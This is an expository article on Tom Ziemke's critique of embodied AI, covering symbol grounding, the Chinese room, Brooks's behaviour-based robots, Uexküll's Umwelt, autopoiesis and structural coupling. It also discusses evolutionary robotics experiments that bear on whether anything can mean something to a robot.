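# Tom Ziemke on embodiment, situatedness and meaning: structural coupling, Umwelt and the critique of embodied AI

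## Background: meaning, robots and the worlds of animals

Since about 1980, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued over whether anything can mean something to a machine. A shopper whose pocket calculator shows "12" takes this to mean twelve euros, but it is hard to see what "12" could be about for the calculator. First-hand meaning is meaning that something has for the system itself, as opposed to meaning that a designer or user reads into it. Grounding is whatever connects a system's internal states to the things they are about, without an outside interpreter.

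The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke took up this question in the 1990s and wrote *Are Robots Embodied?* while at the University of Skövde in Sweden. Many researchers then hoped to give a computer first-hand meaning by having it control a robot. Ziemke, partly in joint work with the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, argued that sensors and motors are not enough for this, because living bodies and their surroundings have shaped each other, whereas a robot's body and tasks come from its designer. Ziemke himself used the example of the calculator in *Rethinking Grounding*, a 1997 conference paper that Crisp (2001) quotes and discusses. He called the calculator's internal representations "extrinsic and ungrounded" and a person's thoughts intrinsic to that person.

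### The Chinese room and the dictionary

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a story of this kind, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will infer that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained general information about what happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the machine literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, called this position "strong AI" and argued against it with a thought experiment.

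Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with a pile of Chinese writing. People outside send in a second pile, with rules in English for matching its characters to those of the first, and then a third pile, with further rules for which characters to hand back. He goes only by the characters' shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first pile a script, the second a story, the third questions, and what he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

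The man in the room has everything the program gives the computer, yet he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. A program has a syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (nothing that makes the symbols stand for anything). The answers have meaning only for the people who wrote the rules and those who read the output.

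Several groups of AI researchers offered replies. One was that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

According to the reply that matters most for Ziemke, which came from Yale, a computer would have genuine understanding if it were put inside a robot with a camera to see and limbs to act. Searle first observed that this gives up part of strong AI, since it makes understanding depend on more than symbol manipulation. He then imagined the room inside the robot. Some of the characters that reach the man now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He has more characters to handle and more rules to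 follow, and he still doesn't know what any of the characters mean.

Searle conceded that if a robot behaved just like a human being over a wide range of situations, people would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind, so long as they knew nothing more about it. He thought they would drop the idea on learning that a formal program accounted for everything it did. He regarded brains as machines, and considered it an empirical question whether something with a different chemistry could do what they do, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. He rejected the claim that the right program is enough for thinking, whatever runs it.

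Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned Searle's objection into a problem for psychologists to work on. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The entry consists of other Chinese words, whose entries lead to more Chinese words, so the search never gets beyond words. Harnad compares it to a merry-go-round. An adult with a first language might still make progress, as code-breakers do with dead scripts, by drawing on what they already know about languages and the world. A learner with no first language could not begin, and a computer that has only symbols is in the same position. One can interpret its symbols systematically, but the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The symbol grounding problem is how to make the interpretation belong to the system itself.

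One common answer was that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this understated the difficulty, because finding the right way is "virtually coextensive with the problem of cognition itself". He did sketch a candidate, using horses as an example. People can tell two horses apart, and they can recognise an animal as a horse. Harnad supposes that inner copies of the shapes horses cast on the retina, which he calls iconic representations, are enough for telling horses apart. These copies aren't enough for recognition, because they blend into one another, and nothing in them marks where horses stop and mules or donkeys begin. Recognition needs detectors, most of them learned, that keep only the features that distinguish horses from everything one might confuse with them. Harnad suggests neural networks as one way to learn such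 detectors, and calls a detector's output a categorical representation. The word "horse" then names a category that the system can already pick out with its senses. Words grounded in this way can be used to define others, so a system that has "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description.

Harnad and Searle are often cited together, but their arguments differ. Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle was targeting neural networks as well as symbolic programs. Harnad raised his problem only for symbolic programs and believed it could be solved. Harnad's problem is still a standard topic in teaching. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) introduces it with the word "chair", which lets people talk about chairs that aren't present and which they understand through their experience of the world.

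### Robots without a model of the world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who did much to start research on embodied AI at MIT in the 1980s, wrote that the term is "having its moment in the sun right now" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) complained that the symbols of classical AI make sense only to an observer who knows from experience what they stand for. Harnad's view was similar, but he wanted to keep the symbols and ground them in sensory input. Brooks reported that the need for traditional symbols soon disappears once a builder has properly connected a machine to its surroundings.

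Rodney Brooks started from what he called the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. In practice, this means using sensors and motors instead of typed input and output. The hypothesis rests on the observation that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it appropriately and often enough can do without an inner copy.

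In a 1991 paper quoted in Ziemke and Sharkey's *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (2001), Brooks named situatedness and embodiment as the cornerstones of the new approach. His robots were situated because they dealt with the here and now and did not use abstract descriptions of it. They were embodied because they had physical bodies, and their movements immediately changed what their sensors registered. Later writers use both terms more broadly. Situatedness generally means that an agent's behaviour arises from ongoing interaction with its physical or social surroundings.

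In a classical robot, one module turned camera images into a description of the scene, another used the description to make a plan, and a third carried out the plan. The robot produced no behaviour until all the modules worked. Brooks instead built layers, each of which ran all the way from sensors to motors and did something useful alone. He added new layers on top of old ones without changing them, and a higher layer could temporarily override the signals of a lower one. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture.

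His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers and a ring of sonar sensors. The lowest layer kept it from bumping into things. It treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and added these forces together to get the direction in which to move. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room and scurry away when anyone came near. The second layer made the robot wander by picking a new random direction about every ten seconds and adding it to the repulsive forces. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them. Because the lowest layer kept pushing the robot away from obstacles, Allen did not follow the chosen course exactly, so the third layer had to measure how far the robot had actually travelled and correct for the difference.

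Herbert, a later and more ambitious robot, wandered through the offices at MIT and took empty soda cans from people's desks. A laser system found something shaped like a can and turned the robot until its arm was in front of it. The arm's modules monitored the wheels, and the arm began to search when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the arm would carry on as if it had found one. No part of the program held a plan for collecting cans. The modules that produced behaviour did not communicate with each other inside the robot, and each responded instead to how the others had changed the robot's position in the world.

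Brooks liked to stress how much of a robot's apparent purpose came from the onlooker. One of his vision programs made a robot follow anything that moved, including a black trash can on a string and a pink plastic flamingo. People watching saw the robot following an object, although the program contained no concept of an object.

Brooks acknowledged that how far this approach could go was a matter of hope. He called physical grounding an empirical hypothesis and tried to make it plausible from the pace of evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing within the last five thousand years. He reasoned that if evolution spent nearly all its time on moving about and staying alive in a changing environment, then language and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once those abilities are in place.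 This is a guess about how difficult abilities are, based on how long they took to evolve. Brooks himself mentioned a rival interpretation, that symbols were the key invention because progress was so rapid once they appeared. He replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own.

The hypothesis is about what it takes to build something intelligent. Whether a robot built this way has first-hand meaning is a separate question, though Ziemke and Sharkey list Brooks and Harnad among those who could be cited for the view that it might, at least in theory. Brooks recognized that a robot's concepts might have to differ from ours. Describing a chair as something to sit on suits people, but the description is probably useless to a robot on wheels, which can neither sit nor climb. He wrote that every animal species has its own perceptual world, and that every kind of robot will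 too, because it has its own nonhuman sensors. He took this idea, and the German word *Merkwelt* for it, from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (born 1864).

### The tick and its world

Jakob von Uexküll, born in Estonia, studied how animals perceive and act. He objected equally to biologists who explained animals as bundles of mechanical reactions and to those who attributed human thoughts to them. He held that animals are subjects and machines are not. What an animal can perceive makes up its perceptual world, and what it can do makes up its world of action. Together they form its Umwelt, the world as one kind of organism perceives and acts in it.

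The idea became famous through the example of the tick, which appears in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (2010), the English edition of a book that Uexküll published in German in 1934. A tick hangs motionless on a branch, then goes through three functional circles in sequence. In each circle, a perceived cue triggers an action that changes or removes the cue.

- **Butyric acid.** A mammal passes close by, and its skin glands give off butyric acid. The smell is the cue. The action is to let go: the tick's legs release the branch and it drops onto the animal. It lands with a shock, and the feel of hair takes over from the smell.
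- **Hair.** Contact with the hair is the second cue, and the action is to move around. This goes on until the tick gets through to the skin, where the hair no longer guides what it does.
- **Warmth.** The heat of the skin is the third cue. The action is to bore in and drink the host's blood.

Uexküll had separate words for the two halves of each circle. The smell is a perceptual cue (*Merkmal*), and the shock of landing is an effector cue (*Wirkmal*), the mark that the tick's own action leaves on its object. He was willing to call the three steps reflexes, each with a demonstrable physical or chemical stimulus, but he was interested in how only three of the hundreds of stimuli a mammal gives off matter to the tick. The tick's whole Umwelt consists of three perceptual cues and three effector cues. Uexküll thought this poverty an advantage because it makes the tick's actions certain, and "security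 is more important than wealth".

The mammal, as a zoologist knows it, therefore need not exist for the tick. Ziemke and Sharkey note that where an observer sees one animal, the tick may have three passing objects: something to drop onto, something to move about on and something to bore into. The meaning of each lies in what the tick does with it. They quote Jakob's son, Thure von Uexküll, who described signs as "instructions to operate", like the navigation marks from which a sailor learns what to do next. Decades before Brooks, Jakob von Uexküll pointed out that the same is true of furniture, since "something to sit on" may mean quite different objects for a dog than for a person.

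Brentari (2013), in *How to make worlds with signs*, argues that an animal's own activity helps to produce its Umwelt, and that this is overlooked when the Umwelt is read as a filter that lets some stimuli through and blocks the rest. He traces the filter reading to German philosophers including Martin Heidegger. Uexküll did write of selection in 1905, but by 1909 he was saying that a stimulus never enters the nervous system. An entirely different process takes its place there and serves as a sign that something has hit the receptor, but does not indicate what that something is like. The sign need not resemble its cause. A circular object could set off a triangular pattern of nerve fibres and the animal would behave just as well. In Uexküll's later work, the animal unconsciously projects its signs outwards and so experiences them as features of the world. The stock of signs varies between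 species, and he suggested that some simple organisms might lack the signs for successive moments and live in an unending present.

The tick has a receptor for butyric acid, which mammals give off. Uexküll did not think that natural selection could explain such matches, and wrote of a master plan in nature. Dorion Sagan, who introduces the English edition of the *Foray*, takes him to suppose something like a human consciousness that directs nature's purposes from outside time and space. Sagan expects most modern readers to find this either bizarrely Kantian or too close to creationism. Readers who accept the concept of Umwelt but not the plan need another explanation of how an organism and its surroundings come to suit each other.

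### What a cell does, and what its surroundings do

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a theory of living systems. In the introduction to their book *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana traces it to a question his medical students kept asking: what do all living things have in common that has stayed the same since life began? He could list features such as growth, reproduction and heredity, but to know when the list was complete, he would already have had to know what a living system was. By 1969 his answer was that living systems are organized in a circle, producing the components they consist of.

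Maturana and Varela call a system autopoietic, from the Greek for self-making, if it continually produces the parts and processes of which it consists and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell is an example. Thousands of chemical reactions inside it produce proteins, fats and other molecules. Some of these molecules drive the reactions, and others form the membrane, without which the ingredients would drift apart and the reactions would stop. Production forms a closed circle, but the cell still constantly takes in food and releases waste.

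Fuchs and Hofkirchner (2010), in *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory*, say that autopoietic systems define, maintain and reproduce themselves. "Reproduce" here refers to the continual renewal of the system's own parts, not to having offspring, which Maturana and Varela treat as a complication that comes later. A mule is therefore as autopoietic as a horse, even though mules are usually sterile.

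The opposite term is allopoietic, which describes a system that produces something other than itself. A car factory is a common example. It makes cars, while other firms build and repair the factory. The cars don't make their own parts either.

Maturana and Varela also distinguish a system's organisation from its structure. The organisation is the set of relations that must hold for the system to be the kind of thing it is. In a cell, this is the circular process of self-production. The structure is the actual components and the relations between them at a given time. A cell constantly replaces its molecules, and it may also grow, thicken its membrane or switch from making one protein to making another. It survives these structural changes as long as self-production continues, but it is dead once that process stops, even if every molecule is still there.

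This distinction lets us say precisely how surroundings affect a living system. When lactose, the sugar in milk, enters a bacterium, the cell can begin to make enzymes that break it down. The lactose triggers this change, but the cell's structure determines what the change is. Lactose contains no instructions for making an enzyme, and a bacterium without the relevant genes would not make these enzymes in the same milk. Maturana and Varela hold that this is true of every encounter between a living system and its surroundings.

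Maturana had reached the same view by studying vision. In the 1960s he and his colleagues tried to explain how pigeons see colour by matching activity in the retina to the light falling on it. This failed because many different mixtures of light produce the same colour experience. They had more success relating the retina's activity to the colours that an observer reports. Maturana concluded that one should treat the activity of the nervous system as determined by the nervous system itself, with the outside world playing only "a triggering role". He also said that a nervous system cannot, in its own operation, distinguish perception from hallucination, but one can accept the point about triggers without accepting this further claim.

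The bacterium also triggers changes in the milk. It turns the sugar into acid, which curdles the milk but would not curdle water, because the structure of the milk determines what the acid does. The sourer milk then triggers further changes in the bacterium, for instance in how hard it works to pump acid out. Structural coupling is Maturana and Varela's term for such a history of mutual changes, by which a living system and its surroundings come to fit each other. Neither side dictates the other's changes. The coupling continues only while the cell keeps producing itself, so it ends if the cell undergoes a change it cannot survive.

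The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, an online reference work on the theory, quotes a 1978 paper in which Maturana describes this fitting on two time scales. During an individual's life, its changing structure stays coupled to a changing medium. Over a lineage, each generation differs a little from the last, and only structures that let organisms go on living in their surroundings persist. The tick's match with the mammal would have arisen mostly over the lineage, and explaining it requires no plan. Some later authors use "structural coupling" more loosely, for any agent and environment that can affect each other.

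Maturana and Uexküll disagree sharply about purpose. For Uexküll, animals have purposes, and the meaning of a cue depends on them. Maturana thought that words such as "purpose", "goal" and "function" describe a system by reference to something else, and so cannot describe what makes it autonomous. He wanted them removed from the definition of life. He also proposed to replace the question of how an organism gets information about its environment with the question of how it comes to have a structure that lets it operate adequately there. He and Varela still spoke of cognition, and they extended it to all living things, including single cells, on the principle that "living as a process is a process of cognition".

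## The argument from history: bodies and worlds that shaped each other

Ziemke applied the idea of structural coupling to the grounding problem in his 1997 paper *Rethinking Grounding*, which he extended into a book chapter in 1999. Students at the University of Southampton, where Harnad taught, quoted the paper at length and argued with it in an email discussion. They included Shaw (2000), in *Ziemke on "Rethinking Grounding"*, and Kyriacou (2001) and Watfa (2001), in separate messages that were both titled *Ziemke*.

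By 1997 researchers had proposed several ways to ground a machine's internal states. They agreed that someone has to "hook" the machine to the world, so that the two affect each other without a human go-between, but they disagreed about what to hook to what. Ziemke sorted them into two camps. Cognitivists see cognition as the manipulation of inner representations, and they try to connect individual representations to what they stand for. Harnad's proposal about horses and zebras mostly belongs in this camp. Enactivists see cognition as embodied action that grows out of the interaction between agent and environment, and they tend to build robots that act without an inner model of the world. Ziemke thought both camps fell short for much the same reason: they connected a ready-made agent to a ready-made environment.

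In numbered form, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system is fully grounded only if everything it does, and every mechanism it does it with, is intrinsic to the system.
2. What a system does is intrinsic to it only if doing it has some value for that system.
3. A mechanism is intrinsic to a system only if it developed as part of that system, in interaction with the system's environment. A mechanism that a designer worked out beforehand is extrinsic.
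4. The artificial systems that researchers have offered as grounded either do things that have no value for them or rely on mechanisms that a designer worked out.
5. Therefore none of these systems is fully grounded.

Ziemke supported the fourth step by going through examples from both camps.

### Regier's spatial labels

Terry Regier, then at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, built a neural network that learned words for where things are. *Learning Perceptually-Grounded Semantics in the L0 Project* describes an early version from 1991. The network receives a simple picture of a shape, called the landmark, and a point in or around it. During training it also receives one correct term for the point's position. There are eight terms (above, below, on, off, inside, outside, to the left of and to the right of), and the network has to learn to apply every term that fits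 to new pictures.

Regier wanted the network to learn as children seem to, without anyone supplying examples of wrong usage. But when it was given only correct examples of "outside", nothing taught the network what to exclude, and it classified even the interior of a triangle as outside the triangle. Regier then treated each correct example of one term as a wrong example of the other seven. But a point above a triangle is also outside it, so many of these supposed wrong examples were actually correct, and the network learned "outside" very poorly. When he gave the implied wrong examples only a little weight, the network learned all eight terms, and it handled triangles well even though it had been trained only on rectangles.

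Ziemke accepted that one could perhaps call the labels grounded, since the network produces them from the picture without anyone's help, but he denied that labelling was intrinsic to the network. A child who has learned "under" can find a ball when told it is under the sofa. Regier's network produces a number for how well "above" fits and does nothing further with it. For labelling to make sense to an agent, Ziemke wrote, the agent would have to be able to use the labels and benefit from them in some way. Shaw later illustrated the point with a machine that recognises faces. It has no reason to recognise them, but it would have one if one of the people it recognised fed it and another switched it off.

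Ziemke then imagined adding the missing parts, so that the labels guided a larger system's behaviour. He thought the labelling mechanism would still be foreign to that system, because its structure came only from "Regier's design ideas".

Regier built a good deal into the network. It receives each landmark as an image of its interior and five key points, which are its centre of mass and the corners of the smallest rectangle that encloses it. The network marks off a region such as "above" with straight lines through these points, so the region moves and grows with the landmark. This largely explains why the network copes with new shapes. A later version learned from short films in which an object moves. In a review of Regier's book *The Human Semantic Potential*, Tabor lists the parts that Regier designed for this version. One node measures the angle between the vertical and a line joining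 the centres of the two objects. Others detect contact or inclusion, or record the highest, lowest and average values that other nodes reach during a film.

One of Regier's main predictions is that no human language has two different prepositions for events that differ only in the order of what happens along the way. Tabor also noticed that this follows trivially from Regier's stipulation that the model would use source, path and destination as its basic notions. Tabor was interested in linguistics and learning, but his review supports Ziemke's description of where the network's representation of space came from.

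It is less clear why this should count against the network. Ziemke compared the labelling mechanism to an artificial heart, whose use can be intrinsic to the patient although the heart itself probably never can be. The comparison clarifies his meaning but weakens his case, because a patient with an artificial heart doesn't mean any less by the word "above". He could reply that a labelling mechanism is more like part of the senses or the brain than like a pump, but what people hear through cochlear implants means something to them, even though engineers decided how the device turns sound into electrical signals. These cases don't refute Ziemke, because the rest of each person has the kind of past he asks for, but they suggest that a system can have first-hand meaning without being fully grounded.

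### Robots built from behaviours

Unlike Regier's network, Brooks's robots can act. Ziemke considered a simple robot of this type with one module that drives it forward and another that takes over whenever there is an obstacle and makes it turn. The robot wanders about without bumping into things. Ziemke accepted that one could consider its actions grounded. An obstacle triggers the turn, the turn changes what the sensors pick up, and nobody has to interpret anything in between.

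Ziemke did not think that physical grounding was enough to ground the modules. Crisp quotes him as saying that it "only offers a pathway for hooking an agent to its environment". Someone in a laboratory chose the modules and decided which would override which. Ziemke called the method "incremental trial and error engineering", and the way Brooks corrected for Allen's drift off course fits that description. An engineer noticed the drift and fixed it, whereas in a line of animals such a fault tends to disappear because the animals that have it leave fewer offspring.

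Watfa thought the problem was that the robot never decides to avoid obstacles. That can't be quite right, because a person who blinks when a fly comes too close doesn't decide to blink either. On Ziemke's account, the blink is still the person's own because the reflex and the eye it protects developed together. Shaw saw little wrong with Regier designing his own mechanism, but found the objection to designed mechanisms more convincing for Brooks's robots, because their modules define everything the agent does.

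### Networks that learn

An obvious remedy is to have the robot learn what to do. The builder connects the robot's sensors to its motors through a neural network, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The robot has to acquire an agent function, a rule that maps everything it has sensed so far to its next movement. Ziemke accepted that one could consider both the learned connection strengths and the behaviour they produce grounded.

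The designer still chooses how many units and layers the network has, which limits what it can learn. A network with no memory of earlier readings, for example, can never learn to behave differently in two corridors that look the same to its sensors. Ziemke thought that the designer's influence was greatest in networks structured in advance, such as Regier's. He also discussed more open designs, including one in which a second network, the context net, rebuilds the connection between sensing and acting at every time step, so that a given sensor reading need not always lead to the same movement. This leaves more to the robot's own activity, but someone still has to design both networks.

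Crisp objected that people are in the same position, because their genes constrain them. No infant chooses the layout of its brain. If an inherited layout doesn't make a child's thoughts foreign to the child, Ziemke needs a reason why a designed layout would make a robot's thoughts foreign to the robot. His reason concerns where the constraints come from.

### Bees, flowers and sonar

Bees can see ultraviolet light, and their vision matches the ultraviolet patterns on flowers. Ziemke took this example from Varela and his co-authors. Such a match could come about because flowers with patterns that bees can see get more visits and set more seed, while bees that can see the patterns find food more quickly. Over many generations, each changes partly because of the other. Ziemke called the result physiological grounding.

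He contrasted the bee with a typical robot of the time, which carried a ring of sonar and infrared detectors "because its designers or buyers considered that useful". He called this judgement "entirely extrinsic to the robot". The sensors may work very well, but they did not evolve through the greater success of earlier robots with sonar, and the walls they detect have not changed in response to robots.

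Ziemke's other example was the human ear, which he said picks up exactly the frequencies that matter for dealing with our surroundings. Here it was mostly the ear that adapted, since voices may have adapted to ears but thunder and falling rocks have not. Even with the bee, the match alone doesn't show how much each side changed. The ancestors of bees may have seen ultraviolet before there were any flowers, in which case the flowers did most of the adapting. These points do little to weaken the contrast with the robot, which requires only that the bee's surroundings helped to form its body and the robot's did not.

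In the 1999 version, Ziemke used the term "natural embodiment" for the kind of embodiment that living systems have. *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) repeats his definition that a naturally embodied system reflects "the history of structural coupling and mutual specification between agent and environment" during which its body took shape. "Mutual specification" means that each side helps to determine what the other is like. The history includes millions of years of the species' evolution and, in many animals, years of individual growth and learning. A robot in an office also affects its surroundings and responds to them, as when its wheels and the carpet wear each other down, but its body did not come from a history of such effects.

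By 2003 Ziemke was calling this notion "historical embodiment", and he admitted that it is not very restrictive. It seems to cover many, if not all, living systems, and it doesn't exclude systems without a physical body. He cites a similar definition by Alexander Riegler, for whom a system is embodied if it has become competent in the environment in which it developed. Riegler expressly included computer programs, provided that they organised themselves and nobody explicitly designed them. The argument from history is therefore an objection to how people were building robots, and it wouldn't apply to a machine with the right kind of past.

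### What "fully grounded" demands

In a fully grounded system, "every aspect, element or internal mechanism is intrinsic to the whole". Ziemke concluded that researchers who want such systems should build complete agents instead of isolated abilities, give them sensors and motors, and let them develop or evolve from the bottom up to some degree. According to Kyriacou, Ziemke thought this would probably take "evolutionary and developmental situated robotics", and that higher mental abilities might come later.

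Ziemke supported this advice by pointing out that the only truly intelligent systems known in 1997 were higher animals, all of which have such a past. That is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that no other method would work, since everything heavier than air that could fly under its own power before aeroplanes had also evolved.

Shaw complained that Ziemke had not really justified the demand for full grounding. He agreed that an agent should understand what it does, but saw no reason why a designer shouldn't determine how its mechanisms work, and could not see how sonar would limit a robot's mind. Harnad agreed, and replied that Ziemke had confused dependence on outside interpretation with dependence on outside design.

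Another student, James Grady, defended the demand. He argued that an action is intrinsic to a robot only if it is an inseparable part of the robot, and that a routine someone made elsewhere and installed will always be a separate part. He concluded that the designer's job is "not to create but to facilitate creation". Grady explains what the demand means but doesn't justify it. He defines "intrinsic" so that nothing from a designer can qualify, and he doesn't say why meaning should require anything intrinsic in that sense. What comes from outside probably doesn't have to remain separate, either. The mitochondria that supply human cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria, and the cells now depend on them.

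Ten years after Ziemke's paper, Hooijmans and Keijzer (2007), in *Robotics, Biological Grounding and the Fregean Tradition*, raised a wider question, which they called the biological grounding problem. Living agents have many features that robots lack, and the problem is to work out which of these a robot needs to count as an agent. A six-legged robot may resemble an insect only in the eyes of human observers. Following Sharkey and Ziemke, they say it is unclear what criteria to apply, or how much it matters if a robot fails to meet them. Without such criteria, nobody can tell whether a network that learns its own connections is closer to having first-hand meaning than one of Brooks's robots, or has merely had less help from its designer.

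Shaw later proposed a milder reading, in which letting a system work out its own behaviour is a sensible way to build artificial intelligence, but not the only way. Experiments can test that claim, but it no longer implies anything about what a designed robot can mean.

Ziemke's complaint about Regier's labels doesn't depend on the demand for full grounding. If Regier had set every connection in his network by hand, but the network's continued existence had depended on getting "above" right, the word would still have been of some use to it.

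## The argument from life: why a robot's functional circles are not an Umwelt

By the late 1990s, researchers were giving robots something like the past that the argument from history requires. Some robots learned from their own successes and failures. Others ran on control networks that had evolved through small random changes over many generations. In their 2001 paper, Ziemke and Sharkey asked whether anything could mean something to such a robot. They argued that learning robots are very different from the machines Uexküll had in mind, but that this difference matters less than it seems to because the robots are not alive.

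### Uexküll on machines

In the early twentieth century the biologist Jacques Loeb explained much animal behaviour as forced movement. In his view, an insect that flies towards a light is doing basically the same thing as a plant that bends towards one. When J. J. Hammond built a machine that steered towards light, Loeb counted it as evidence that instinct and will are mechanical too. Uexküll thought Loeb had left out the animal itself, the subject that perceives and acts.

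According to Uexküll, each kind of living tissue responds in its own way to whatever acts on it. Muscle contracts, for example, and the optic nerve produces a sensation of light. A whole animal's response also depends on its past. He thought this dependence could only come from growth, and machines don't grow. He called machines heteronomous because people build in their rules and only people can change them. An organism is autonomous because its rules arise from its own organisation. It also contains the living material it needs to repair itself, whereas a watchmaker has to repair a broken watch.

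Organisms and machines are also formed in opposite ways. A watchmaker first makes the hands, springs and wheels, then fits them to a centrepiece. A newt starts as a single cell, and its organs bud outwards. Uexküll called the watch's construction centripetal and the newt's centrifugal. He concluded that machines act according to plans, while organisms are acting plans.

Uexküll also wrote that living tissue has a "specific" life-energy in addition to physical energy. Ziemke and Sharkey reject the reading of this as vitalism, the doctrine that a special force animates living things, because Uexküll accepted that ordinary physical and chemical stimuli set off the tick's reflexes. Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, interprets him as an organicist, for whom living wholes have qualities of their own without any extra force. Ziemke and Sharkey's argument doesn't need the life-energy,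 because they restate Uexküll's contrast in Maturana and Varela's terms, as one between autopoietic organisms and allopoietic machines.

### Boxes, pictures and a circle on the floor

Ziemke and Sharkey imagine a wheeled robot in a room with boxes on the floor and pictures on the walls. Its infrared sensors detect nearby solid objects, and its neural network has learned to keep it moving without hitting anything. When a box comes within range, the network turns the robot away. The box then drops out of range, and the sensors register free space. This is a functional circle in form, since a cue triggers an action that removes the cue. They write that the boxes mean "obstacle" to the robot. The pictures mean nothing to it, because its sensors can't pick them out and it has no use for them.

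They warn readers not to take words like "meaning", "experience" and "perception" literally when applied to a robot. They omit the quotation marks only to avoid putting them around every term.

If signals in its network run only from sensors to motors and training is over, the robot among the boxes is still what Thure von Uexküll called a trivial machine, in which the same input always produces the same output. A network with feedback can respond differently to the same sensor readings, because some of its earlier activity returns as input. Lisa Meeden trained a toy-car-like robot with such a network to approach a light and avoid it by turns. In some versions of the experiment, nothing in the surroundings indicated which it should do, so the network had to keep track of its current goal. Ziemke and Sharkey cautiously compare this with how food means more to a hungry animal than to a full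 one.

Ziemke published a harder version of the problem in 1999, using a miniature wheeled robot called the Khepera. The robot had to approach objects inside a circle and avoid identical objects outside it. It could sense the boundary line only while crossing it, so it had to retain some trace of the crossing. Ziemke and Thieme (2002), in *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, recall that ordinary feedback networks managed this kind of task by circulating different patterns of activity depending on whether the robot was inside or outside the circle. Ziemke's other solution used the context net described earlier, which rebuilds the connections between sensors and motors.

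Ziemke and Thieme give the equations for one network of this kind. Leaving out some constants, the motor output at time *t* is

*o*(*t*) = *f*(*W*(*t*) · *i*(*t*)),

where *i*(*t*) is the list of sensor readings, *W*(*t*) is a table of connection strengths, and *f* squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The network also computes an internal state *s*(*t*) from the readings, and a decision unit turns this state into a single number. If the number is at least 0.5, the context net replaces the table:

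*W*(*t* + 1) = *V* · *s*(*t*).

If it is lower, the old table stays in place. *V* holds the context net's own connection strengths, which artificial evolution has set and which don't change while the robot runs. In the circle task, crossing the line can give the robot a new table, so that the reading that used to make it turn away now makes it drive up to the object.

Phil Husbands and colleagues left still more to evolution. They evolved networks that steered a robot with a camera towards a white paper triangle and away from rectangles. Evolution also selected which parts of the image the network used, often just two pixels. The researchers found the networks hard to understand and often very different from anything they would have designed.

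From cases like these, Ziemke and Sharkey concluded that learning robots share several features that Uexküll had reserved for organisms. Their responses depend on their past, and they use internal signals that their designers did not fully determine and often can't interpret. A single control network can also divide itself during training into parts that handle different situations, which is more like a newt's development than a watch's assembly. But Ziemke and Sharkey don't list self-repair among the shared features, and people usually still assemble the robot's body from parts.

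They were more critical of some experiments with language. Luc Steels and Paul Vogt had robots meet, scan their surroundings, settle on an object and agree on a word for it. If neither robot had a word, they made one up, and the words gradually spread through the group. Ziemke and Sharkey objected that the robots used the words only for labelling, and Ziemke had made the same objection to Regier's network. In a simulation by Angelo Cangelosi and Domenico Parisi, the signals did have a use. Agents had to find edible mushrooms and avoid poisonous ones, and each depended on another agent's signal to tell which kind it was approaching. After 1,000 generations they had evolved a simple shared code. The mushroom signals meet the standard of usefulness much better than the robots' words, but the mushrooms affect which agents the program copies, under a rule the researchers wrote, rather than nourishing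 or poisoning them.

### The robot that follows a cricket's song

A female cricket finds a mate by moving towards the male's calling song. Henrik Lund, Barbara Webb and John Hallam built a robot that also moves towards the song, using a wheeled Khepera with two microphones. The microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears, and in that one respect the robot's body resembled a cricket's. Ziemke notes in *Are Robots Embodied?* that this spacing reduced the processing the robot needed to pick out the right frequencies.

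Ziemke and Sharkey accept that one might say the song "carries meaning" for both the cricket and the robot, since both use it to reach its source. But nobody thinks the robot goes there to mate. For the cricket, finding a male is part of its life-task, Uexküll's term for the purpose of an organism's activity from the organism's own standpoint. The robot has no life-task and approaches the song because researchers wanted to model how crickets do so. Ziemke and Sharkey conclude that the robot's behaviour is meaningful only to those researchers.

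A cricket's search for a mate is a slightly awkward example here. Ziemke and Sharkey say that the behaviour is meaningful for the cricket "(or its species)". The qualification matters because mating produces more crickets but doesn't help this cricket keep producing its own parts, which is what makes it autopoietic. A bacterium swimming towards sugar would have contrasted just as clearly with the robot, and would have been a better example because the bacterium uses the sugar to build and run itself.

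### What the robot lacks

The robot has no life-task, and its designers choose its task, start the training and decide whether it has succeeded. In one of Ziemke and Thieme's experiments, a simulated Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side and then had to turn towards that side at a junction. Over 1,000 generations, the researchers bred new networks from those that reached the goal most reliably. In another experiment, they made the opposite turn the correct one. Only the researchers' scoring differed, so the robot was no better or worse off either way.

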